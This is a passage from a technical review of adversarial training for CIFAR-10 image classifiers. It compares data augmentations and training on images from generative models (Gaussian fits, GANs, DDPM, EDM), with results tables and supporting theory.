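The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In each row, the baseline uses pad-and-crop and the same weight averaging setting.

| Method | Network | Averaging | Baseline → method | Training cost | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment with consistency penalty | WRN-34-10 | No | 51.24% → 54.08% | Two attacks per image | Loss |
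| IDBH | WRN-34-10 | No | 53.42% → 55.83% | Search of 413 GPU-hours on a ResNet-18 | None |
| IDBH | ResNet-18 | Yes | 49.18% → 51.73% | As above | None |
| DAJAT, two AutoAugment copies | WRN-34-10 | Yes | 55.87% → 56.96% | 4% less time per epoch on a ResNet-18 | Loss, normalization, attack steps |
| AROID | WRN-34-10 | No | 52.26% → 55.91% | Up to 44% more computation | None |
| AROID | WRN-34-10 | Yes | 54.29% → 56.67% | As above | None |

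Only the gain within a row is meaningful, because the three WRN-34-10 baselines without averaging differ by up to 2.2 points, almost as much as the methods gain. Li and colleagues measured 55.29% for IDBH, half a point below its original result, so AROID's lead over IDBH depends on which result one uses. DAJAT's baseline is even stronger because it already includes TRADES and weight perturbation.

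The IDBH and AROID rows isolate the augmentation and show that it can raise the peak without averaging or a changed loss, though averaging adds to the gain. The evidence is mixed for CutMix, which Rebuffi and colleagues had made effective through averaging. Li and colleagues measured a gain of 1.12 points without averaging and 1.74 with it on the WRN-34-10, but averaging barely changed the gain on the ResNet-18.

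Results on unbalanced data support the view that variety helps. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Among RandAugment's transformations, only the contrast change improved robust accuracy under 20-step PGD when used alone. Three others clearly lowered it, yet including them in the full pool still helped.

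Researchers continue to vary the augmentation. *DAT* (2024), for example, mixes the amplitudes of image frequencies instead of pixel values. The choice of augmentation doesn't always matter, though. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares defences on CIFAR-100 under different augmentations. With plain adversarial training, a WRN-34-10 reaches 27.55% accuracy under AutoAttack with one augmentation and 27.24% with another, a difference within the variation between runs.

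A well-chosen augmentation can also add to the benefit of new photographs. With the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images of Carmon and colleagues, AROID raised the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 57.95% to 61.49%. CutMix, by contrast, had lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with the same images. With 50 million generated images instead, AROID added only 0.17 points.

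## Training on images from a generative model (2021–2022)

A generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce any number of new images that resemble them, so no photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images are needed. Many researchers doubted that this would help, because generated images tended to lack variety, and classifiers trained on them did worse than classifiers trained on the original images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) began with a very crude generator.

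For each class, they used principal component analysis to reduce the 3,072 values of each of the 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates, keeping the directions in which the images vary most. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to these coordinates, drew 100,000 random points from it, and turned the points back into images. The results are extremely blurry, but when these images made up 20% of each batch, a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy under AA+MT rose from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain of 0.93 points is about what TRADES had added to ordinary adversarial training in 2020.

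The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It is more than twice the standard deviation between baseline runs, and the blurry images helped at every share of original images between 50% and 90%. Below 50%, robust accuracy dropped.

Gowal and colleagues ran this test because they suspected that crops, patches and blends stay too close to the originals. They thought added images should be varied and complement the training set, ideally by coming from the same source as the training images without duplicating them. The Gaussian samples are varied and don't duplicate the training images, but they don't look like photographs. If even these samples help, a better generator might help much more.

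### Generate, label and mix

The full method is robust self-training with a different source of images:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier, without any attack, on the 50,000 training images. The classifier, a WRN-28-10, reached 95.68% clean accuracy.
2. Sample from the generative model until there are 100,000 images per class, or one million in total, using the classifier to assign pseudo-labels where the generator supplies no class.
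3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

The third step minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,x+\delta,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss on the original images. The second is the same loss on images from the generator's distribution D̂, with the ordinary classifier's prediction g(x) as the label. The weight α is the share given to the original images. At α = 1 the method is plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the new classifier is trained only on generated images. In their experiments, Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

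The original share determines how often the network trains on each image. Training for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 uses about 20 million images, counting repeats. Without generated images, the network trains on each original 400 times. At an original share of 30%, it trains on each original about 120 times and on each of the million generated images about 14 times.

A higher share of original images in each batch makes the average training image more realistic and its label more reliable, but provides fewer new images. The best share therefore depends on the generator. The blurry Gaussian samples worked best when they made up a fifth of each batch, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues used 70% generated images by default.

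### When generated images would be enough

To explain why poor images can help, Gowal and colleagues asked under what conditions training on generated images alone would give the best possible robust classifier. Let X be the set of realistic images, f\* the function that gives their true labels, μ the distribution of real images and μ̂ the distribution of generated ones. For a network of limited capacity, two conditions are sufficient:

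- **Accurate labels:** g(x) = f\*(x) for every x in X.
- **An exact generator:** μ̂(W) = μ(W) for every measurable set W of realistic images, so each kind of image is as common among the generated images as among the real ones.

When these conditions all hold, training on generated images is the same problem as training on unlimited real ones. This result does not cover blurry images, which badly violate the second condition.

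If the network has unlimited capacity, two weaker conditions can replace the exact generator:

- **No adversarial samples:** the generator never produces an image that lies within ε of a realistic image x but receives a different label from g. In symbols, μ̂({x + δ : x ∈ X, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, g(x + δ) ≠ g(x)}) = 0.
- **Coverage:** μ̂(W) > 0 for every open set W of realistic images, so the generator has some chance of producing an image near any realistic one.

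The difference arises because a small network can't classify every image correctly under attack, so it matters how often each kind appears in training. If most of the images are blurry, the network uses most of its capacity on them. An unlimited network can fit every image, because the first condition ensures that no two images require different labels for the same point. Once its error on the generated images is zero, coverage ensures that its error on realistic images is zero too, however rare they were in training.

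A random sample is unlikely to violate the ban on adversarial samples, although an ordinary classifier makes mistakes very close to almost every image. Strong attacks that can't use gradients still need thousands of attempts to find one of these mistakes.

The Gaussian generator does not strictly meet the coverage condition, because its samples for each class come from a 200-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and almost every photograph lies outside that slice. Real networks also lack unlimited capacity. The conditions therefore suggest why imperfect images can be useful, but they don't prove that the blurry ones had to help.

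Gowal and colleagues also tested what happens when the condition on labels fails, by replacing the 95.68% accurate classifier with one that was only 74.47% accurate. With a million images from DDPM, the best generator they tried, a WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% using the better labels. The weaker classifier got about a quarter of test images wrong, but using its labels reduced the 6.3-point gain by only about 2.6 points. This is consistent with the tolerance for wrong labels in the Gaussian model of 2019.

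Coverage is harder to test because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. The experiment therefore used images from another generator, BigGAN, in place of real photographs and tested the networks on unseen BigGAN images. Of the training images, 99% were Gaussian samples and 1% were BigGAN images from a growing number of classes. With all ten classes present, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. When BigGAN images made up most of the training set, the networks differed much less. Capacity can thus partly make up for a poor generator, as the theory predicts. However, BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify under attack, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs.

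### Complementarity and coverage

Gowal and colleagues compared four better generators, all trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into random codes and to reconstruct them. DDPM, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images and produces a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

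To test whether the new images complement the training set, they repeated the nearest-neighbour test that Rebuffi and colleagues had applied to augmented images, but with features from a different image-recognition network. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator. If the generator's output were indistinguishable from real images, about a third of the neighbours should come from each set. If the generator had only memorized its training images, all the neighbours would come from the training set, even though its FID, the usual measure of distance from real images, would be almost perfect.

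They also measured coverage, the percentage of test images that are the nearest test-set neighbour of at least one generated image. Even real images don't reach 100%, because several can share the same nearest neighbour. The CIFAR-10 training images cover 52.27% of the test set.

| Source of images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source | Test coverage | FID | Robust accuracy (AA+MT) |
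|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | 7.71 | – |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

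The robust accuracies are for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images at the best original share for each generator.

Nine in ten mixup images lie closest to a training image, which fits the view that blending images adds little new. The nearest neighbors of DDPM images are split almost evenly between the training set, the test set and other DDPM images, and DDPM images cover nearly as much of the test set as real training images do. Most VDVAE and BigGAN images lie closest to other images from the same model, so they are either too similar to each other or too far from real images.

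These measures depend on the features used to compare images. With those features, 60% of CutMix images are closest to a training image, compared with 84% on the earlier visual-similarity measure of Rebuffi and colleagues. DDPM images also looked less like new photographs on the earlier measure, where 22% were closest to a training image, 20% to a test image and 58% to a generated image. The corresponding figures for photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images were 30%, 29% and 41%.

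The evidence on memorization is similarly uncertain. Gowal and colleagues saw a sign of slight memorization in StyleGAN2 because more of its images were closest to a training image than to a test image, but the difference was only 91 images in 10,000, which could be chance. When they repeated the comparison with visual-similarity features, 31.20% of DDPM images were closest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image, a difference too large to be chance.

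The five generators rank in the same order by test coverage as by robust accuracy, while FID wrongly ranks StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. But coverage doesn't explain the size of the differences in robust accuracy. StyleGAN2 and DDPM are less than a point apart in coverage and 2.56 points apart in robust accuracy.

The comparison is also affected by how the images were selected. For BigGAN and VDVAE, Gowal and colleagues generated five million images and kept those that the ordinary classifier scored highest for each class. This filter worsened BigGAN's FID from 11.07 to 13.78, perhaps because it favoured typical images over unusual ones. Some of BigGAN's lack of variety may therefore come from the filter.

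### Generated images without any originals

The generators differed most clearly when Gowal and colleagues trained without any original images. A WRN-28-10 trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, 4 points more than the same network trained on the original images. With only BigGAN images, it reached 43.34%.

The networks' results on new images from the generators that produced their training data help explain this. The network trained on BigGAN images had learned a much easier problem than classifying real images: under attack, it classified about 95% of new BigGAN images correctly, over 50 points more than on real test images. For the network trained on DDPM images, robust accuracy was about 64% on new DDPM images, less than 6 points higher than on real ones.

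In the training curves of Rebuffi and colleagues, DDPM images were the only generated images that stopped robust overfitting. With images from BigGAN or VDVAE, robust accuracy still fell after the learning rate dropped.

### From one million images to 100 million

A generator can keep producing images, so Gowal and colleagues also trained on 100 million DDPM samples. The table compares the results with those from training on the 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs. All results are under AA+MT with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

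| Network | Originals only | 1 million DDPM images | 100 million DDPM images | 500,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% | 63.05% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% | 65.88% |

The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images was more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained on only the original images, although the larger network has over 20 times as many parameters. The best robust accuracy, 66.10%, was slightly above the 65.87% that led RobustBench among networks trained with external data, but below the 66.56% that Rebuffi and colleagues had reached by combining photographs with CutMix.

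The runs with 100 million images lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. It took 200 times as many generated images to match the photographs in robust accuracy, and the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy was still nearly 2 points lower, at 87.50% compared with 89.42%.

Generating images on this scale takes a lot of computing time. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, a parallel project at Princeton, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) also trained classifiers on DDPM images. They needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards to generate a million CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, 100 million would take over three months. The images only have to be generated once, however, and both groups published theirs for others to use.

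Adding CutMix to a million DDPM images gave mixed results, as it had with photographs. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, it left the WRN-28-10 at 60.73% but raised the WRN-70-16 from 63.58% to 64.20%. Under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, it helped both models, raising the WRN-70-16 from 78.31% to 80.38%.

DDPM images also helped on other small-image datasets, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On SVHN, a million images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, at 2.48 points, possibly because the classifier supplying the pseudo-labels was only 79.98% accurate.

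On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 26.66%, but this result relied on external data because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which contains many more photographs than Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet, the gain was less than one percentage point.

### How close the generator has to be

All the CIFAR-10 generators learned from the same 50,000 images that the classifier already had, which raises the question of how their output can add anything. Sehwag and colleagues partly answered this by working out how much robustness a classifier can lose when it moves from generated images to real ones.

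They measure robustness as the average distance an attacker must move an image before the classifier h gets it wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y}d(x,x')\Big]$$

To compare the real distribution D with the generated one D̃, imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This smallest average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd. If both distributions have the same proportion of each class, then for every classifier

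$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose a real image x is paired with a generated image x̃, and x′ is the closest point to x that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from x̃ to x′ is at most d(x̃, x) + d(x, x′), so the generated image is at most d(x̃, x) further from a mistake than the real one. Averaging over all pairs gives one side of the bound, and swapping the real and generated images gives the other.

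A classifier trained only on the 50,000 original photographs loses much of its robustness on new images. Generated images can shrink this loss by providing more training examples, but the generator's inaccuracy adds a second loss of at most cwd. Generated images are worthwhile if they reduce the first loss by more than they add through the second. Mixing in original photographs helps a little, since a share p of real data lowers the bound on the second loss to (1 − p)·cwd.

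Sehwag and colleagues show that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every classifier, but a particular training method might still lose far less than the bound allows. More importantly, the bound doesn't explain how a generator trained on only 50,000 images comes close enough to the real distribution. The bound also concerns average distance, whereas robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under any perturbation up to a fixed size.

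Estimating cwd from samples is difficult, so they proposed a substitute called ARC. They trained a network to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbed both kinds, and repeated this for a range of perturbation limits. ARC is the area between the curve of the network's accuracy against the perturbation limit and the 50% line. If the two kinds of image are close, a small perturbation makes them indistinguishable, and ARC is small. Accuracy without an attacker is a poor measure of closeness, because a ResNet-18 could tell even DDPM images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy.

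To test ARC, they drew a million images from each of seven generators, trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on those images alone, and measured its robust accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
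| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID ranks them poorly. WGAN-ALP has a much worse FID than the two BigGAN variants but gives about 10 points more robust accuracy. DDPM is again the only generator whose images, used alone, give better results than the original images. The BigGAN variants do badly here too, so the filter used by Gowal and colleagues is probably not the main reason for BigGAN's weak results.

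Seven generators are a small test of ARC. Sehwag and colleagues proved that cwd is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC proves that a generator is far from the real distribution, but a small one doesn't prove that it is close. Using the trained discriminators to pick the most realistic individual images added only about half a point over random samples under the ℓ∞ limit.

The two groups got different results with StyleGAN images. With a WRN-34-10, Sehwag and colleagues reached 60.6% accuracy under AutoAttack by adding ten million DDPM images to the originals, but only 52.5% with StyleGAN images, slightly below the 53.1% of the published TRADES network. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points with StyleGAN2. One difference between the studies is that Gowal and colleagues tuned the share of original images separately for each generator. The 7.5-point gain from DDPM is less certain because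 the baseline came from an earlier paper with different training settings and half as many training images per step.

### Where the extra information comes from

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, used simple models to study what a generator can contribute. They split the excess error under attack into two main parts. The first comes from wrong pseudo-labels, and the second comes from differences between generated and real inputs and from the limited number of inputs.

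In these models, pseudo-labeled images add nothing to ordinary training, because the new classifier reproduces the one that supplied the labels. Robust training is different because the best robust classifier depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on how they relate to the labels.

Their linear regression example shows why. Suppose the label is y = θ₀·x plus noise, and the inputs x are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. The best model on clean data is θ₀, whatever Σ is. Under attack, the best model is

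$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

for some λ > 0 that depends on the strength of the attack. If the features are uncorrelated, this multiplies the weight on each one by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the feature's variance. With λ = 1, a feature with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. The reason is that a perturbation of fixed size does more damage to a feature that varies little. A learner therefore needs the variances to decide how far to trust each feature, and it can estimate them from inputs without labels.

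That explains why additional photographs help, but not why a generator helps when it has to estimate Σ from the same training set. The generator's built-in assumptions matter here. Xing and colleagues consider inputs whose features have a known order, with only weak correlations between features that are far apart in it. A generator that uses this fact can ignore most of the noise in the observed correlations, which makes its estimate of Σ much more accurate.

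With d features and n training examples, the squared error of the plain estimate is of order d/n. If the correlations decay fast enough, the error of the better estimate is of order n^(1/3)/n. For d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the numerator falls from 3,072 to about 37, ignoring constants. The error contributed by the generator is then negligible compared with the error contributed by the labels. Standard adversarial training has no obvious way to use such knowledge about the inputs, but it can train on images from a generator that uses it.

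The generated images add only what the generator inferred from the original images, using assumptions that the classifier doesn't make. The experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Every generator was trained on the same 50,000 images, yet the resulting robust accuracy ranged from 55.37% to 60.73%. Apart from the effect of filtering, the difference must come from how each generator interpolates between its training images. A generator plausibly learns more about the inputs than a classifier does, because it must model all 3,072 values of an image rather than predict one label.

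The theory covers only linear and logistic models under ℓ2 attacks, and its main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the training set. The covariance example does not make this independence assumption. It shows that a generator can in principle add useful information, but it does not identify which assumptions in a diffusion model do so for photographs.

The same theory explains the effect of the blurry Gaussian samples better than the conditions for unlimited capacity do. Images from a poor generator reduce the random error that comes from having few training examples, but they also pull the classifier towards the wrong distribution. For small amounts of generated data, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the amount, while the error from the wrong distribution grows with the square of that amount. A small amount can therefore help even if a large amount does harm.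 Gowal and colleagues saw this pattern when the blurry images helped as a fifth of each batch but hurt when they made up more than half.

Xing and colleagues proved that, in their model, a larger set of generated images always gives a better result if the generated data has the right weight, even when the generator is poor. Doubling the number of images while halving the weight on each reduces the random error and leaves the bias towards the wrong distribution unchanged.

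They checked this on the small CIFAR-10 task of distinguishing airplanes from cars with 1,000 labeled images. The extra images were photographs, half of them airplanes and cars and half from other classes, to imitate an imperfect generator. With 2,000 extra images, robust accuracy was 76.1% when every image counted equally and 79.6% with the best weighting. With 18,000, the figures were 86.2% and 87.5%.

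These results show that adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 original images leaves much of their information unused. If those images contained too little information for robustness, images derived from them could not have matched the robust accuracy gained from half a million new ones. However, recovering the unused information took a well-designed generator, a hundred million samples and five times as many epochs.

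## Better diffusion models and better use of them (2023–2026)

Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million DDPM images to match the robustness gained from half a million photographs. Diffusion models improved quickly over the next two years, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether newer ones would also produce more robust classifiers. It kept most of Rebuffi and colleagues' training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model. The best robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without external data rose from 66.11% to 70.69%.

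Wang and colleagues also changed how the generated images get their labels. The DDPM used in 2021 was unconditional, so an ordinary classifier had to supply pseudo-labels. They used a class-conditional EDM, which generates an image of a requested class, and that class serves as the label.

To build their set of one million images, they generated five million, 500,000 per class. They scored each image with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, they used every generated image.

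EDM needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. Generating five million images took 11 hours on four graphics cards, whereas Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four older cards to generate one million DDPM images.

### What FID measures and how much it matters

Wang and colleagues judged image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images as wholes. A standard image-recognition network first turns each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

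$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

For a single feature with standard deviation s, the FID is (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (sᵣ − s_g)². A generator whose images are right on average but too similar to each other therefore has a poor FID.

Wang and colleagues varied FID by changing the number of denoising steps. For each setting, they trained a WRN-28-10 on the original images and one million generated ones. They calculated FID by comparing 50,000 generated images with the CIFAR-10 training set. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, as in their other CIFAR-10 results unless stated otherwise.

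| Denoising steps | Class-conditional: FID | Clean | Robust | Unconditional: FID | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% | 2.01 | 89.44% | 62.24% |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding very poor images. With class-conditional images, increasing the steps from 5 to 10 raised robust accuracy by 5 points, and increasing them from 10 to 20 added only half a point. Five repetitions of the 20-step run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the half-point gain is probably real, but the differences between 20 and 40 steps are less certain.

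However, FID doesn't fully determine robustness. The class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than the unconditional images made in 20, yet training on them gave slightly higher robust accuracy and 1.2 points more clean accuracy. Better labels are a plausible reason.

FID is even less reliable for comparing different kinds of generator, as Sehwag and colleagues had found. Gowal and colleagues raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by about 1.5 points with BigGAN images, which had an FID of 13.78. The five-step EDM images have a much worse FID of 35.54 but raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points from almost the same baseline.

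Within one family of diffusion models, lower FID went with higher robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues changed only the numerical method used to generate images from an older unconditional diffusion model. FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites later work in which better synthetic images also made adversarial training more compute-efficient.

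The experiment with the older model also helps explain where the improvement over 2021 came from. All four rows use a WRN-28-10 and one million generated images:

| Generator and training procedure | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, procedure of Rebuffi and colleagues | about 3.2 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| Older unconditional model, new procedure | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
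| Unconditional EDM, new procedure | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| Class-conditional EDM, new procedure | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

By this rough estimate, the better generator contributed about 1.0 of the 2.6 points and class-conditional generation about 0.9. Changes in the training procedure probably account for the remaining 0.7. One such change, label smoothing, spreads a tenth of each label's weight evenly across all classes. In a separate test, it raised robust accuracy by 0.52 points.

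Class-conditional generation should help more on CIFAR-100, where pseudo-labels are less accurate. The gain over DDPM images was larger there, at 3.6 points (from 32.06% to 35.65%). But FID also improved more, from 5.58 to 2.09, so this result can't show which change was responsible.

### More images or longer training

As in the 2021 experiments, training for 400 epochs with 30% original images uses 14 million generated images, counting repeats. This total does not depend on how many images the generator has produced, so each image appears less often when the generated set is larger.

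| Generated images | Average uses of each | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

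Robust overfitting became milder as the set grew and disappeared at 500,000 images. Training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose. With enough different images, the network could no longer fit them all closely, and what it learned carried over better to new ones.

The bottom of the table provides little evidence about the value of 50 million images, because the network trained on at most 28% of them. Going from one million to five million images also changes more than the quantity, since the larger set includes the images that the selection had removed from the smaller one.

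Longer training increased the benefit of the larger generated sets. Wang and colleagues trained the same network with 20 million generated images, a 20% share of original images and larger batches. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered this accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

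At 1,600 epochs, the number of images also mattered somewhat more. Five million gave 66.34%, 20 million gave 67.14%, and 50 million gave 67.17%. With 20 million, each image appeared only 3.2 times on average, so a larger set could remove little repetition.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after 500,000 images to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10. Capacity is probably part of the explanation, because the larger WRN-70-16's lead grew from 2.2 points with one million images to 3.5 with 50 million. But the WRN-28-10 gained 3.6 points from longer training, so the short runs had also stopped too soon.

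Their best network, a WRN-70-16, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. Each epoch used 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones. Over the whole run, each original image therefore appeared 400 times and each generated image 1.6 times on average.

In plain adversarial training for 400 epochs, each original image is used 400 times, and robust accuracy falls 9 points from its peak. The WRN-28-10 trained for 2,000 epochs with 20 million generated images also used each original 400 times, but its robust accuracy fell only 0.05 points. Repeating the originals 400 times therefore does almost no harm if most of each batch consists of images that rarely repeat.

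Two other settings, β and batch size, behaved differently than in earlier work. In TRADES, a higher β normally trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. With a million EDM images, raising β from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 91.12% to 90.25% without raising robust accuracy, which went from 63.35% to 63.19%. Wang and colleagues also recommend large batches, since robust accuracy rose from 63.90% with 128 images per batch to 65.50% with 2,048. The evidence for large batches is weaker, because training with 512 images per batch gave 65.21% in that comparison but 64.05% in the sweep of image counts, even though the reported settings appear nearly the same.

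### Results across benchmarks

The largest network beat every earlier entry on RobustBench, including those trained on external photographs. All results in this table are for a WRN-70-16 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Benchmark | Best earlier result, no external data | Best earlier result, external data | EDM, 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.11% (88.74%) | 66.58% (92.23%) | 70.69% (93.25%) |
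| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 80.42% (92.41%) | 82.32% (95.74%) | 84.86% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.64% (63.56%) | 36.88% (69.15%) | 42.67% (75.22%) |

The first row allows a fairly close comparison of the generators. Gowal and colleagues also trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size, but on twice as many images, and the EDM images still gave 4.58 points more. With one million images, EDM's lead over the best DDPM result for the same network was only 1.34 points, so the generator's quality mattered more in the larger experiment. This fits the theory of Xing and colleagues, in which more generated images reduce the random error but not the error caused by an inaccurate generator.

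The comparison with photographs is less even because Wang and colleagues didn't use their own procedure to retrain on the 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, so photographs might also have given better results with it. The result does show that a classifier can reach 70.69% robust accuracy using only information from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and their labels. That is over 13 points more than a network of the same size had reached in 2020 by training on those images directly.

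On Tiny ImageNet, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the generator's training data. Robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and 31.30% with images from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Most of the gain with the ImageNet-trained EDM came with access to many more photographs. A generator trained only on the classifier's own training set may therefore help less on other datasets than it did on CIFAR-10.

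The images are also useful with other robust training losses. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, train the network to increase the distance between each image and the nearest class boundary. With generated data from Wang and colleagues, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.89% robust accuracy and 93.69% clean accuracy.

Training and image generation both take a lot of computing, but training now takes far more. At the reported speed, training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes almost two weeks on eight graphics cards, while generating the 50 million images takes about four and a half days on four cards.

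### Augmentation on top of generated images

Wang and colleagues next tried replacing pad-and-crop with the augmentations that had helped on the original images alone. They trained a WRN-28-10 with one million EDM images:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference from pad-and-crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12% | 63.35% | – |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% | −0.05 points |
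| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% | −0.11 points |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% | −0.23 points |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% | −0.49 points |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% | −0.54 points |

When training included generated images, Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment and IDBH all failed to improve robust accuracy. The differences for Cutout and IDBH were within the variation between runs, while AutoAugment and CutMix probably did some harm. IDBH had raised robust accuracy by about 2.5 points without generated images, so nearly all of its benefit disappeared. This makes sense if IDBH helped mainly by adding variety, which a million new images provide more directly.

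The CutMix result appears to conflict with Gowal and colleagues, who reported that CutMix works well with generated data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the implementation, but network size may explain at least as much. With DDPM images, CutMix had helped a WRN-70-16 but not a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues tested CutMix only on the smaller network, where the small loss they found is close to the earlier result, so their experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for larger networks.

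### Steering the generator

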